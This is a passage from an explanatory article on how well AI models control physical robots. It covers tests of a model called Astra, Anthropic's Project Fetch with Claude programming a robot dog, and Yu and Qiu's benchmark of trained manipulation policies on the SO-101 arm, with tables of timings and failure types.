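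Zhang and colleagues had the impression that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely. Their notes from further tests on a Franka arm and a two-armed humanoid fit this. Astra avoided large rotations that might have improved contact, and when an object or liquid was moving, it sometimes described a correction too late to make it. On the humanoid, it spilled some water by pouring from too high and failed to get toast into a slot.

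Usually understanding the task is a weak safety guarantee for a robot that can hurt someone. The model that led Zhang and colleagues' simulated leaderboard also generated the commands that damaged their equipment. They call for safety checks and stopping mechanisms that don't depend on the model's judgement.

In September, Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots and AI models, published a report on Astra's handling of objects that seemed more encouraging. According to Zhang and colleagues, early reports by Robocurve and another group showed strong results on selected tasks with real robots, but each used a small, custom set of tasks and its own way of connecting the model to the robot. These results establish that Astra can control a physical arm, but they don't allow a comparison with trained policies or with the later trials described above.

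### A robot dog and a beach ball

Language models can also operate a robot by writing its software. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, had to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't. Claude Opus 4.1, the model they used, could not do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

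Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, gave most of the same programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Over three trials, these were the results for the four tasks that both human teams had finished:

| Who did the programming | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
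| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The speed-up is large, but it applies to work such as connecting to the camera and the laser distance sensor. With a fifth task included, detecting the ball in the camera images, Opus 4.7 averaged about 12 minutes, compared with 264 for the team with Claude. None of these tasks required the robot dog to touch anything, and it came with its own walking software.

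Bringing the ball back did require contact, and Opus 4.7 failed to do it. As with the purple block, the push has to come from the far side. Opus 4.7's program moved the dog behind the ball, so its plan for where to make contact was right. But its pushes were too poorly controlled to bring the ball back, which makes the failure "imprecise execution".

A beach ball is harder to push accurately than a block because it keeps rolling after the push, and a slightly crooked push sends it further and further off course. People using a hand-held controller learned to correct for this after some practice. The programs the human teams wrote in 2025 also failed, but a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably do it with more time and better supporting software.

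### Trained policies drop things too

Training on robot movements seems the obvious remedy for a general model that understands a task but carries it out badly. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested such training on a cheap tabletop arm. They trained four policies on 100 human demonstrations of each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy then made 20 attempts at each task, for 320 in all. Three of the policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). The fourth, ACT, learned only from the demonstrations.

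Yu and Qiu separated execution failures, meaning unstable grasps and repeated movements that achieve nothing, from semantic failures, in which the policy acts on a mistaken idea of the scene. The middle columns are shares of failed attempts:

| Policy | Success rate | Execution failures | Semantic failures | Recovered from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 34% | 93% | 98% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 33% | 94% | 70% | 3% |
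| Wall-X | 51% | 100% | 62% | 21% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 91% | 46% | 31% |

According to the paper, each failed attempt received one main label, but the percentages add up to far more than 100, so most must have had several. For ACT, semantic failures were slightly more common than execution failures.

Yu and Qiu also use "semantic" loosely in their count of errors. In one of their examples, a policy misses its grasp and then moves as if it were carrying the object, which isn't a misunderstanding of what the object is for. Under the rule of labelling the earliest error, this is "imprecise execution" followed by "false belief of success".

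The underlying counts are better evidence that execution is the more persistent problem. Each policy made 80 attempts. The number with a semantic failure fell from 52 with ACT to 16 with π0.5, the stronger policy. The number with an unstable grasp fell less, from 50 to 32.

Colour sorting was meant to test whether a policy could pick out the right block. π0.5 failed 18 of its 20 attempts. Yu and Qiu recorded an unstable grasp in all 18 and a semantic failure in only five. The SO-101 has imprecise motors and some play in its joints, so π0.5 would probably have succeeded in a few more attempts with a better arm.
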